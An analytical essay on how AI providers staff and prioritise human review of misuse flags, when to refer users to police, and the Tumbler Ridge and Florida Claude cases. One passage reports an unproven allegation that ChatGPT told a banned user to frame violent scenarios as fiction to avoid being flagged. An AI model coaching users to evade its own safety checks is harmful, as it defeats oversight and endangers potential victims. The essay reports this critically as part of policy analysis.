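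Some cases also take far longer than five minutes. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen OpenAI employees discussed the posts of one user, who months later became the prime suspect in the Tumbler Ridge school shooting. If a dozen people each spent an hour on a case, it would take as much time as 144 five-minute reviews.

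OpenAI has described the reviewers who handle cases of planned violence as a small team authorized to ban accounts. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*. According to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), trained reviewers also help detect possible signs of serious self-harm by teenagers before the company alerts parents. These tasks require different skills, so a provider can't treat its reviewers as interchangeable.

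Facebook's staffing shows that a large company can employ as many reviewers as the provider in the running example needs. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures for spring 2023, which were 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. At the same ratio, the provider would employ 750 people, almost exactly the number it needs. The close match is a coincidence, because the right ratio depends on how much the filter flags and how long each case takes.

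### Ways to cut the load

A provider that can't hire 740 people can send reviewers fewer cases or make each case quicker to review. The table compares four options for a team of 60. In this example, the 5,760 highest-scoring flags contain 600 of the 940 harmful exchanges, the full set of flags comes from 20,000 accounts, and an AI summary omits the decisive detail in 5% of harmful cases. All the figures are invented.

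| Option | Work to do each day | Reviewers needed to finish it | Harmful exchanges that 60 reviewers identify |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| No change | 51,000 cases, 5 minutes each | 530 | 106 |
| Raise the review threshold | 5,760 cases, 5 minutes each | 60 | 600 |
| Review a random sample | 5,760 cases, 5 minutes each | 60 | 106 |
| Group cases by account | 20,000 accounts, 8 minutes each | 330 | 169 |
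| Add an AI summary | 51,000 cases, 2 minutes each | 210 | 252 |

Raising the review threshold works best here, and it doesn't have to change what the filter blocks. But it leaves 340 harmful exchanges a day unreviewed. These have lower scores and probably include the best disguised ones. The change also hurts honest users, because reviewers no longer see the cases of wrongly blocked users with fairly low scores, which are the easiest to clear.

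A random sample of flags lets the provider see what it would miss by reviewing only those above a score threshold, though it finds no more harmful exchanges than working through the queue in order. Reviewing 1,000 random flags takes about ten shifts and should turn up about 18 harmful exchanges, enough to estimate that between 1% and 3% of all flags are correct. A provider could therefore assign most of its reviewers to the highest-scoring flags and a few to a random sample.

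Grouping flags by account saves time because a reviewer reads the account's history once instead of once per flag. It can also reveal a series of small requests that add up to an attack. But a reviewer who has just read nine harmless conversations may skim the tenth. Grouping also fails when one person uses several accounts. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that the Tumbler Ridge suspect opened a second account after OpenAI deactivated the first. According to the article, OpenAI says it didn't know about the second account until after the shooting.

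A reviewer who reads a summary sees only what another model included, and may repeat that model's mistakes. If the provider had enough staff to read every case in full, relying on the summaries in this example instead would make reviewers miss 47 more harmful cases a day. But with 60 reviewers, the same summaries more than double the number of harmful cases found, because most cases would otherwise get no review.

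### An admission rule that takes the queue into account

The cost rule used earlier to set thresholds assigns every review the same fixed cost, which assumes the provider can buy as many reviews as it wants. When reviewers are scarce, the real drawback of a review is the delay it causes for other cases, which rises and falls with the queue.

Lykouris and Weng include this delay in a model of content moderation. Platforms usually review every post whose estimated harm lies between two fixed thresholds. Lykouris and Weng argue that this method ignores the length of the queue and considers only the average harm of each type of post, not how much the harm varies within that type.

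An invented example shows the second fault. Type A posts are all slightly harmful, with a net harm between 0 and 0.2 if they stay up and an average of 0.1. Of type B posts, 90% are harmless and removing one would lose 1, while 10% are harmful and do 4 units of harm if they stay up. The average net harm of keeping a type B post is therefore −0.5. Type A's average is closer to zero, so fixed thresholds would favor it for review. But the platform can remove every type A post without error, so reviewing them gains nothing. For type B, the better automatic choice is to keep every post, but this loses an average of 0.4 per post, so reviewers should look at type B.

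The model divides time into short periods and lets at most one new post arrive in each. The software sees a post's type, such as text or video with certain features, but not its true harm. A post of type *k* does a constant amount of harm or good in every period of its lifetime, ℓ*ₖ*, the time during which people view it. The platform then makes three decisions:

1. **Classification.** It immediately keeps or removes the post, whichever has the lower expected loss for that type. This decision stands unless a reviewer reverses it.
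2. **Admission.** It decides whether to add the post to the review queue as well.
3. **Scheduling.** When a reviewer is available, it picks a waiting post for review.

Let *rₖ* be the expected loss per period from relying on the automatic decision. In the notation used earlier for costs, this is the smaller of *pH* and (1 − *p*)*L*, the expected losses from passing and blocking. Over the post's lifetime, the loss comes to *rₖ*ℓ*ₖ*. If *Qₖ* posts of the same type are already waiting, the rule admits the new post when

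β*rₖ*ℓ*ₖ* ≥ *Qₖ*.

The left side is β times the loss that a review could prevent. The right side is a proxy for the delay that one more case would cause. Lykouris and Weng set β to 1/√(*K*ℓₘₐₓ), where *K* is the number of types and ℓₘₐₓ is the longest lifetime.

With four types and a longest lifetime of 10,000 periods, β is 1/200. If a long-lived type has an expected loss of 0.4 per period, the platform admits a new post of that type for review as long as no more than 20 are waiting. If the expected loss is 0.04, the limit is two. If the loss is 0.4 but the lifetime is only 500 periods, the limit is one. During a surge, the platform may therefore turn away a post that it would have admitted on a quiet night.

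To choose the next post for review, the platform multiplies the number of waiting posts of each type by how fast a reviewer can handle that type. It picks the type with the highest product and sends the oldest post of that type. Suppose 30 text posts and 40 videos are waiting, and a reviewer has a 50% chance of finishing a text post in a period and a 20% chance of finishing a video. The products are 15 for text and 8 for video, so the reviewer takes a text post.

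### How much the rule gains

Lykouris and Weng measure a policy by its average regret, which is its loss per period minus the loss of an idealized benchmark. In the benchmark, the number of reviewers is equally limited, but the number of arriving cases is known in advance and delay causes no loss.

The paper first examines two extreme policies in a simple case. One post arrives in every period, and a single reviewer has a 50% chance of finishing a review in that time. The benchmark reviews half the posts and loses *r*ℓ/2 per period. A policy with no human review loses *r*ℓ, so its regret is *r*ℓ/2. A policy that sends everything to the reviewer also does badly, with regret of at least *r*ℓ/6 over a long enough time. The queue grows until posts wait longer than their lifetimes, by which time a correct verdict no longer helps. The 60 reviewers in the running example would have the same problem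 if they took the oldest case first.

Fixed thresholds can be as bad as having no reviewers. If every new post scores just outside the review band, the reviewers sit idle while the software makes mistakes they could have corrected. The worst-case regret of fixed-threshold policies therefore grows in proportion to ℓₘₐₓ.

The queue-based rule avoids this by balancing two losses. A higher β admits more posts, which prevents more automatic mistakes but lengthens the queue. Because admission stops once the queue for a type passes its limit, the queue never holds more than β*rₖ*ℓ*ₖ* + 1 posts of that type. Leaving out constants, the average regret is at most

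*w*/β + *K*(βℓₘₐₓ + 1).

The first term is the extra loss from posts that the rule leaves to the software, and the second is the loss from delay. Here *w* is the number of periods over which the benchmark may spread its reviewing capacity. With the chosen β, the bound becomes

*O*(*w*√(*K*ℓₘₐₓ) + *K*),

where *O* means "at most, up to a constant factor". If posts stay up 100 times as long, the bound's main term grows only tenfold, while the worst-case regret of a fixed threshold grows a hundredfold. Lykouris and Weng also construct a case in which every deterministic policy that keeps to one unchanging rule has a regret of at least √ℓₘₐₓ/6, so no such rule can improve on the square root.

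These results describe how regret grows, but a provider can't use them to work out how many bad decisions it would avoid next month. The team also reports substantial gains in simulations, including over rules that adapt to changing conditions but ignore congestion. That is encouraging, though a simulation with a few types of post is much simpler than a live queue.

### Cases that never reach a reviewer

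The basic rule assumes that the platform already knows each type's average harm. In practice, the platform learns this from reviewers' verdicts, which it has only for reviewed posts. A common remedy is to estimate *rₖ* optimistically, so that the platform admits little-known types to review more readily and learns about them.

Lykouris and Weng give an example in which optimism fails. Half of all text posts and 95% of videos are harmful, but the platform starts with no data on videos. Videos arrive only after the queue has filled with text posts, and they have much shorter lifetimes. The text queue is always longer, so the scheduler never picks a video. The platform never learns that nearly all videos are harmful, so it leaves them all up.

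The solution is to reserve a separate place in the queue, ahead of all other posts, for a single post whose type the platform still can't classify with confidence. This adds a term of roughly *K*ℓₘₐₓ/√*T* to the bound on average regret, where *T* is the number of periods, so the regret due to learning shrinks over time. A further version groups types that take about equally long to review and learns from features they share, because a platform with thousands of types can't learn about each one separately.

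A misuse filter could easily have the same problem. If fraud cases fill the queue every day, a new kind of biological request might wait behind them for weeks, and the classifier would get no labeled examples of it to learn from. Reserving a few reviewers for unfamiliar cases would take up little of the review capacity. In the running example, three of the 60 reviewers could look at 288 such cases a day.

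### When reviewers get cases wrong

All of these results assume that a reviewer always sees a post's true harm. Lykouris and Weng acknowledge that this is a simplification, but it strongly affects the rule. In the earlier cost example, having a reviewer who missed one harmful case in ten check a typical flagged post was worse than blocking the post. Under the rule, that review would still count as a saving and take up scarce reviewer time.

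To correct this, a provider can replace *rₖ* with the loss that a review prevents, which is the loss from the automatic decision minus the expected loss from the reviewer's mistakes. If the result is negative, a reviewer may still recommend action against the account but shouldn't be able to release the request on their own. The provider should also check whether reviewers make more mistakes as the queue grows, because hurried reviewers may clear more cases per shift but miss more of the harmful ones.

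Reviewers' mistakes can also spread to the classifier. Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines*, study systems in which the same fallible people decide the difficult cases and supply the training labels. They describe two groups of cases and suppose that each reviewer is always right on one group but no better than a coin flip on the other. If a share α of reviewers are weak on the first group and the rest are weak on the second, a randomly chosen reviewer has an accuracy of

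- 1 − α/2 on the first group
- (1 + α)/2 on the second.

Suppose that 80% of a provider's reviewers always judge violent threats correctly but can only guess at cybersecurity cases, and that the other 20% have the opposite strengths. A random reviewer would then judge 90% of threats correctly but only 60% of cyber cases. In general, if the larger group makes up a share α of the reviewers, the gap in accuracy is α − 0.5. Keswani and colleagues prove that repeated training on the reviewers' combined verdicts doesn't narrow this gap, because the system treats the majority's mistakes as correct answers. More reviews of the same kind would give the classifier more wrong labels.

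Their remedy is to use what the provider already knows about its reviewers, such as their training or background, to match them with suitable cases from the start. The system then has fairly accurate labels to learn from and can adjust the matching later. They report that this worked on two tasks. A misuse team would send malware cases to security specialists and pathogen cases to biologists. However, separate queues use people less efficiently. A biologist may have nothing to do while malware cases pile up, and asking her to help would bring back the errors that the matching was meant to prevent.

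### From posts to conversations

A model of social media posts fits one part of misuse review quite well. When a filter wrongly restricts an honest user's account, she loses something every day until a reviewer restores it, just as a platform loses something every day that a good post stays down. The loss from delay then grows at a roughly steady rate, as the model assumes.

The fit is worse for harmful answers because a late review of a conversation can prevent only further answers, while taking down a post after an hour prevents all its later views. A provider should therefore base ℓ on how long a reviewer can still change the outcome, which may be weeks for a long project and close to zero for a single dangerous answer.

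The assumption that harm accumulates steadily fails for planned violence. If a user writes on Monday about an attack on Friday, a review on Tuesday is almost as good as one on Monday, but a review on Saturday is too late. A model that spreads the loss evenly over five days would assign the same loss to a delay from Monday to Tuesday as to one from Thursday to Friday.

The model also treats the harm in each post as independent of other posts of the same type. But conversations from one account are closely related, so a reviewer who finds a weapons project in one has good reason to read the others immediately. Lykouris and Weng let arrivals vary over time, but they assume that users don't change their behavior in response to the rule, whereas people who misuse an AI system may. The idea of counting the delay each case causes against it still applies to AI conversations, but the guarantees about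 regret would need new proofs.

### Which case comes first

The scheduling rule doesn't use severity or deadlines directly. Severity matters indirectly because the admission rule allows longer queues for more serious types, and the scheduler favors longer queues. This helps with common types of serious cases but does little for rare ones. A single threat of violence may wait behind 20 cases of credit card fraud because it is the only case in its queue.

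Consider an invented morning on which one reviewer starts at 9:00 with four cases, each of which takes an hour:

| Case, in order of arrival | Must be finished by | Expected loss if late |
|---|---|---:|
| Fake product reviews | Noon today | 5 |
| Repeated questions about making a toxin | Friday next week | 500 |
| Threat against a named person | 10:30 today | 300 |
| Phishing emails, ready to send | 10:00 today | 10 |

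If the reviewer works in order of arrival, she finishes the fake reviews at 10:00 and the toxin case at 11:00. By then it is too late for the threat and the phishing emails, and the loss is 310. Starting with the most severe case gives the same loss, because she spends the first hour on the toxin questions, which could have waited a week. If she works by deadline, she stops the phishing emails but can't finish the threat by 10:30, so the loss is 300. The best choice is to start with the threat and give up on the phishing emails. She can still finish the other two in time, and the loss is only 10.

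Reviewers can take cases in order of arrival, severity or deadline, and each order suits different conditions. Order of arrival is fair to honest users who are waiting for someone to lift a restriction, and it keeps old cases from waiting forever. Lykouris and Weng use it within each group of similar posts, partly because it limits how long the classifier waits for labels. Order of severity makes sense when all cases are equally urgent. If one reviewer has all the cases in hand and it is possible to meet every deadline, taking the earliest deadline first will do so. This fails when there are too many cases to finish on time, because minor cases with early deadlines use up the time for serious ones.

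An overloaded team therefore needs to combine methods, such as setting aside cases that can safely wait, ranking the rest by the expected loss that each minute of review would prevent, and moving waiting cases up as their deadlines approach. It should also take cases out of the urgent queue once their deadlines have passed. A late review may still justify closing the account or provide a useful label, but it shouldn't delay cases where review can still prevent harm.

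Prioritizing cases by deadline requires knowing the deadline, and many users never state one. OpenAI says its criteria for referring a case to the police are flexible because a user may not explicitly discuss the target, means and timing of planned violence. A provider that treated cases without a date as less urgent would put some of the most dangerous ones at the back of the queue. It would be safer to assume an early deadline whenever a threat looks credible.

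Doing this sorting by hand would occupy most of the team. A 30-second look at each of the 51,000 daily flags takes 425 hours, or the full shifts of 53 of the 60 reviewers. An automatic check could instead search each flagged conversation for dates, named people, places and access to weapons. If it marked 1% of flags as urgent, six reviewers with shifts spread around the clock could read all 510 within the day. The other 54 could work through the rest of the queue and would still find some urgent cases that the check had missed.

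## What reviewers decide, from account bans to police referrals

A reviewer who opens an urgent case can dismiss the flag, warn the user, restrict the account, ban it or refer the user to the police. A mistaken dismissal may let an attack go ahead. The other decisions all hurt a harmless user, but by very different amounts.

| Decision | What the reviewer needs to establish | What a harmless user loses if she is wrong |
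|---|---|---|
| Dismiss | A harmless reading that fits the whole conversation | Nothing |
| Warn | A probable breach of the rules, perhaps an accidental one | Some peace of mind |
| Restrict | A pattern of risky requests on one subject | Part of the service, until an appeal succeeds |
| Ban | A clear and serious breach | The account and the work saved in it |
| Refer | Signs that the user may hurt someone, with enough detail for police to act on | Privacy, and possibly liberty |

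Suppose a user has spent three evenings asking for scenes of a school shooting. If the scenes belong to a novel with characters and a plot, the reviewer can dismiss the flag. If he keeps asking for more gore than the rules allow, she can warn him, then restrict or ban his account if he continues. If he names his old school and asks when the caretaker unlocks the doors, she has to consider referring him to the police.

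A transcript may be enough to justify a ban, because a ban depends on what the user has already written. Deciding whether to refer him to the police is harder because it requires predicting what he will do next, and the transcript is often a poor guide to that. Someone can break the rules on violent content without meaning what he writes, and someone planning an attack may ask only about opening hours. A provider can therefore reasonably ban a user without referring him, but it then stops seeing what he writes, at least on that account.

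### Referral as a second cost problem

The threshold for calling the police involves the same kind of trade as the threshold for blocking a request, with much larger losses on both sides. Let *q* be the probability that the user will attack someone if nobody intervenes, *s* the chance that a referral prevents the attack, *V* the loss from an attack and *W* the loss from sending police to a harmless person. Referring has the lower expected loss when *qsV* is greater than (1 − *q*)*W*, which means

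*q* > *W*/(*W* + *sV*).

In a hypothetical example, a wrongful police contact does 1 unit of harm, an attack does 5,000, and police prevent one in five of the attacks they hear about. Referring a user to the police is then justified if the probability of an attack is above about 0.1%. For cases at that threshold, the provider would send police to about a thousand harmless people for each real attacker, and to about five thousand for each attack prevented. Anyone who finds that unacceptable must think a wrongful contact does more than 1 unit of harm. If it does 50, the threshold rises to nearly 5%.

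Suppose that reviewers find 20,000 accounts a year with disturbing talk of violence, and that ten of these users will attack someone. The 1,000 most worrying accounts include six of the ten attackers. With the original weights for each harm, referring those 1,000 prevents 1.2 attacks a year on average, a gain of 6,000 against a loss of 994. Referring the other 19,000 would prevent another 0.8, a gain of 4,000 against a loss of about 19,000, so the provider should refer only the first group.

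The police also have limited time. If they can follow up only 1,000 reports a year and can't tell which ones matter, a provider that refers all 20,000 accounts reduces the expected number of prevented attacks from 1.2 a year to 0.1. In the opinion article *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, cybersecurity specialist Bruno (2026) objects to blanket reporting partly because it would overwhelm police.

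OpenAI told the Globe and Mail that referring users to police too often could distress a young person if officers turned up unannounced, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by Edelson, a plaintiffs' law firm critical of the company.

### Tumbler Ridge: the established facts

In February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a British Columbia town of about 2,400. Particle.news' *OpenAI Flagged Tumbler Ridge Suspect in 2025* dates the attack to February 10. She killed her mother and half-brother at home, and five students and an education assistant at the secondary school. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), citing police, reported about 25 injured.

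In a letter of February 26 to Canada's AI minister, O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the attacker's account in June 2025 and that human reviewers then considered whether it broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it, because the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning". Its system for catching banned users missed the attacker's second account. OpenAI found that account only after the attacker's name became public, and then gave it to the police.

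OpenAI also confirmed that staff had considered a referral, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported the disagreement among them. The Decoder, citing the Journal, reports that the user had described gun violence over several days and that management decided against calling the police. The RCMP, Canada's federal police, confirmed that OpenAI contacted it after the shooting, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*.

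Published versions of the threshold differ. In O'Leary's letter, the threshold is planning that is credible *and* imminent, while The Standard quotes an OpenAI statement that refers to a "credible or imminent plan". A believable threat with no date attached would meet only the second version. The letter is the more reliable text, and under its wording the decision in June may have followed the rule, since the attack was almost eight months away.

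If so, the rule was at fault. Waiting for a threat to become imminent makes sense if the provider can keep watching the user and refer her later. But OpenAI also banned her account, so it would have seen a later plan only if it had recognized her on a new account. When a provider bans someone over possible violence, it should therefore apply a lower threshold for referral, because it may not get another chance to make one.

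OpenAI has since loosened the rule, and O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria the company would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered it today. That is a serious but limited concession, because almost any looser rule would cover such a well-known case. To judge the new rule, one would need to know how many other accounts OpenAI refers under it and what police find when they follow up.

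Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized in April for the failure to alert police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", as Fortune reported. Eby had already asked for a national threshold for when AI companies must report users.

### Tumbler Ridge: the allegations

In early September, witnesses to the shooting announced 30 new lawsuits against OpenAI. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports Eby's claim that the company had walked away from mediation. The province and the local school district sued OpenAI and Altman on September 21 in the US district court in San Francisco. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* lists the main claims as negligence, a defective product and "aiding and abetting a mass shooting".

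The complaint goes further than OpenAI's own account. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, it alleges that the reviewers concluded the user posed a credible risk and recommended a referral, and that the company's leaders overruled them. If that is true, better reviewers would have made no difference, but it would have mattered whether a reviewer could call the police without a manager's approval, or whether a manager who refused had to record why.

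According to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, Mother Jones reported in September that OpenAI banned the first account for discussing an attack on a famous shopping mall. The magazine also reported that ChatGPT then advised the user, on the second account, to present violent scenarios as fiction to "never get flagged again". OpenAI didn't respond to requests for comment on the article, and no court has tested the claims. If they are accurate, the failure on the second account lay with the model and its automatic checks as well as with any reviewer. A named mall would also weaken the argument that the June conversations were too vague to report.

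The complaint asserts that one phone call could have prevented the attack. This is the hardest claim to prove, because it depends on what police would have found in the summer of 2025 and what they could lawfully have done about it. In the formula above, the claim is about *s*, which nobody has measured for reports of this kind. Bruno, who supports stricter rules, warns against assuming either that the chatbot caused the attack or that a report would certainly have stopped it.

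British Columbia complains that OpenAI refuses to show it the conversations, while the RCMP says every company complied with its requests. Both can be true, since police in a criminal investigation have legal powers that a provincial government lacks.

### An arrest over a Claude conversation

In the Florida case, a woman in Lee County wrote to Anthropic's Claude on September 26, 2026, that she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office, according to an arrest report described in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*. A message the next day allegedly mentioned a new gun. Anthropic's system escalated the conversation to a human reviewer, who judged the threat credible, and the company reported it to the police. Deputies detained the woman at home without incident, and court records list a felony charge dated September 30. The press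 reported the case in October.

She told investigators that she used Claude as a kind of diary. RMF24's *Kobieta z Florydy usłyszała zarzuty po rozmowie z chatbotem*, a Polish report that relies on the technology site TechSpot, adds that she denied intending an attack. She is due to be arraigned on November 2, and the charge remains an allegation.

The charge raises the legal question of whether a message to a chatbot can count as a written threat. McArthur (2022), an investigative reporter at a local television station, quotes the statute as covering a written threat that someone sends or posts "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person". A private diary presumably doesn't meet that test, but a chatbot conversation might. In this case, the person who viewed it was apparently the company's own reviewer. A court may decide that users who accept the provider's terms know that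 someone could read their words, or it may decide that a message to software isn't a threat to anybody.

The harm from a wrongful referral, *W*, also depends on the police who receive it. McArthur found that officers had used the same law to arrest at least two dozen children in Lee County since the start of 2020. A provider that expects officers to just have a quiet talk with the user at home will underestimate *W* in a place where a report usually leads to a felony charge.

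Other referrals have ended differently. In August, Anthropic told San Francisco police that a user had threatened its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and claimed to have bought a rifle. Police neither arrested nor charged the user. OpenAI reported a Florida man to the FBI after he talked to ChatGPT in March about killing his former girlfriend. He pleaded guilty to charges that included written threats, and a judge sentenced him to eight years' probation. A few cases like these can't show how often referrals are right, because an arrest makes the news far more often than a police visit that doesn't lead to one.

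If police visit someone and no attack follows, even complete records might not show whether the visit prevented an attack or frightened a person who was only venting. If a provider fails to refer someone who then carries out an attack, the mistake is public and leads to lawsuits. Providers hear mostly about false blocks with ordinary refusals, but with referrals the most visible error is the failure to act, so they have a strong incentive to refer too many people.

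### The privacy objection

Privacy advocates object to the occasional wrongful police visit and also to the monitoring itself, since a provider has to scan everyone's conversations to find the few dangerous users. People tell chatbots things they wouldn't say to a friend. Angry or violent thoughts are common, and people have long dealt with them by writing them down privately. If a provider may report what they write, people will censor themselves, including some of those who most need a calming answer or a crisis line number.

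The objection is also partly constitutional. Police who want to read a private diary normally need a warrant, which means persuading a judge that they have grounds. When a company reads the diary and chooses to pass it on, nobody outside the company has checked the grounds beforehand. The user can't contest a decision she doesn't know about, and the company, unlike a judge, may face a lawsuit if it stays silent.

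In Canada the objection has focused on Bill C-34, a proposed online safety law. The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that the bill would cause self-censorship and expose conversations to police review. It notes that chatbots would have to direct users in crisis to an "appropriate" service, which it says might include the police. That reading looks strained, because the government describes the duty as pointing users towards human help, without mentioning giving their names to anyone. The broader worry has more support, because Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement of the bill's effects on constitutional rights, lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages.

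British Columbia answers the privacy argument by pointing out that OpenAI already held the attacker's name, email address and approximate location, and that its privacy policy allowed it to share personal data with authorities to protect the public. This is a good response to a company that claims it couldn't act, but it doesn't address users' objection that the company shouldn't have such broad discretion over what they wrote in private.

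A narrow rule for referrals would address part of the objection. The provider could send police only the passages that show the threat, keep the conversation out of reach of other departments, and tell the user about the referral once it is safe to do so. It could also publish how many users it refers. These measures would limit the damage from each mistake, but they wouldn't satisfy someone who objects to the scanning itself.

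### What the companies say they will do

OpenAI now uses the revised standard in O'Leary's letter, which requires an imminent and credible risk to other people but no longer requires the user to spell out a plan. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. It made an exception for teenagers a few weeks later, when Altman wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025) that the company would try to reach the parents of a suicidal user under 18, and would contact the authorities if it couldn't reach them and the danger was imminent.

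The cost rule partly supports this split. When a user threatens someone else, that person has no say and no warning, whereas an adult user who threatens only herself is both the person at risk and the one who loses her privacy. Sending armed officers to her door may also make things worse. A crisis line that she can choose to call has a much lower *W*.

Anthropic's privacy policy, effective September 10, allows disclosure if the company believes in good faith that it is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or to property. Tom's Hardware points out that the company's report on government requests uses a narrower standard for emergencies, which must involve danger of death or serious physical injury. The report lists no emergency requests from police in the second half of 2025, but it leaves out referrals Anthropic makes on its own initiative, so cases like the Florida one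 wouldn't appear in it.

Google and Microsoft have published similar permissions in policies that cover all their services. Google says it may give information to a government agency if it reasonably believes this can prevent someone from dying or suffering serious physical harm. Microsoft's privacy statement allows disclosure to help prevent loss of life or serious injury. Gemini and Copilot users can't learn from either policy how specific a threat must be before a reviewer reports it.

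All four companies reserve the right to call the police, but none promises to. Their policies therefore give almost no assurance to users who want privacy or to neighbors who want protection.

### What the law requires

Canada's proposed rules, in Bill C-34, were still not law on September 29, 2026, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). The government introduced the bill on June 10, and Parliament of Canada's *C-34* (2026) lists it as awaiting debate at second reading.

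Canada's Bill C-34 would require chatbot services to interrupt the conversation when a user expresses an intention to hurt himself or others, and direct him to immediate human support. The bill is much less strict about police referrals. According to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*, a new Digital Safety Commission would issue guidelines on when services should notify the RCMP of a risk of death or serious harm. McCarthy Tétrault, a Canadian law firm, says companies would also have to publish any protocol they have for escalating such risks and disclose how often they notify police.

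This falls short of the duty to report that many people wanted after Tumbler Ridge, but the disclosure rule may be the more useful part. A provider that published 10 referrals a year and one that published 10,000 would both have to explain their numbers, and researchers could compare the figures with what police found. However, the bill, the Government of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act*, may not cover every AI product. It defines a chatbot partly by its ability to simulate lasting relationships such as friendship, which might leave out a specialized coding tool.

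British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, wants the federal government to amend the Criminal Code so that prosecutors can hold AI companies responsible. The federal justice minister's office replied that criminal law already applies to technology companies as it does to others. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, told The Canadian Press that existing offences and Bill C-34 together would be enough.

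In the United States, federal law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, but it leaves reports of planned violence to their judgment. The Stored Communications Act lets a provider disclose messages to the government if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure. The courts could still create a duty to report through negligence cases such as British Columbia's. One precedent is California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), which held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient threatens. But a company that reads flagged messages from strangers has a much weaker relationship with them than a therapist has with a patient, and the victims at Tumbler Ridge may have been harder to identify in advance than the one in *Tarasoff*.

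The European Union has gone furthest in requiring referrals. Article 18 of its Digital Services Act (2022) obliges hosting services to inform the authorities promptly if they become aware of information that makes them suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. Suspicion is a lower threshold than a credible and imminent plan. But the act defines hosting as storing information that users provide, and it was written with websites and social networks in mind, so it is less clear how far the duty covers private conversations with a model.

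### How reliable reviewers are

A referral rule works only as well as the people who apply it, and experiments in other kinds of work give reasons for concern. One is that people disagree about what they read. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2017) asked crowd workers whether Wikipedia comments contained personal attacks, collecting about ten judgments on each of more than 100,000 comments. The workers' agreement was 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Trained reviewers with a detailed policy should agree more than crowd workers, but those who review violent threats have to guess at intentions, whereas an insult is visible in the text.

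People also tend to miss things that are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task modeled on baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Experience doesn't prevent this. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 without it to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

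In the running example, 1.8% of the cases the cascade sends to reviewers are harmful, which is close to the rate in the worst condition of Wolfe's experiment. At the same miss rate, reviewers who checked the whole queue would miss about 280 of the 940 harmful cases. The real figure could be much lower, because reading a conversation at one's own pace is a different task from scanning a picture. Still, the experiments are another reason to review the highest-scoring flags separately. About one in ten of those is harmful, so reviewers would see real cases often enough to stay alert.

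Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* that when targets are rare, people mainly become less willing to report them, not worse at telling them from other objects. Several attempts to correct this failed, but a short burst of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback made people more willing to report targets, and the effect lasted through a long stretch of rare ones. A misuse team could do the same at the start of each shift, using old cases whose outcome it knows.

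Reviewers may also defer to the software that flagged the case. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings, some deliberately wrong, that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

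Human reviewers may notice what the classifier got wrong, but a reviewer who first sees a score of 0.97 and a summary headed "credible threat" will often agree with the classifier. As a simple precaution, the system can hide the score until the reviewer has recorded a provisional verdict. This takes a few extra seconds per case, which is practical for referrals even if it isn't for all 51,000 daily flags.

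Adding a second reviewer reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose, with invented rates, that each reviewer recognizes 70% of dangerous users and would wrongly refer 2% of harmless ones, and that their mistakes are independent. If both must agree before a referral, they wrongly refer only 0.04% of harmless users, but they also refer only 49% of dangerous ones. If either can refer alone, they refer 91% of dangerous users and about 4% of harmless ones. A sensible compromise is to let either reviewer send a case to a specialist in threat assessment, who then decides whether to refer it to the police.

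### Who reads the conversations, and what it does to them

The privacy objection and reviewers' welfare both depend on how many people see the material, and people outside misuse teams also see it. Google's privacy notice for Gemini has warned users not to enter confidential information they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’* describes reports in September that outside contractors working on Microsoft Copilot's image editor could see users' prompts, uploaded photos and edited images. Some assignments contained sexual, disturbing or possibly illegal material. The contractors' job was to rate how accurately the software had edited a picture, not to flag dangerous content.

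Under that arrangement, strangers see users' private material but have no clear instruction to report evidence of a crime when they find it. A provider should either keep such material away from people doing quality checks or give them a way to pass it to the misuse team.

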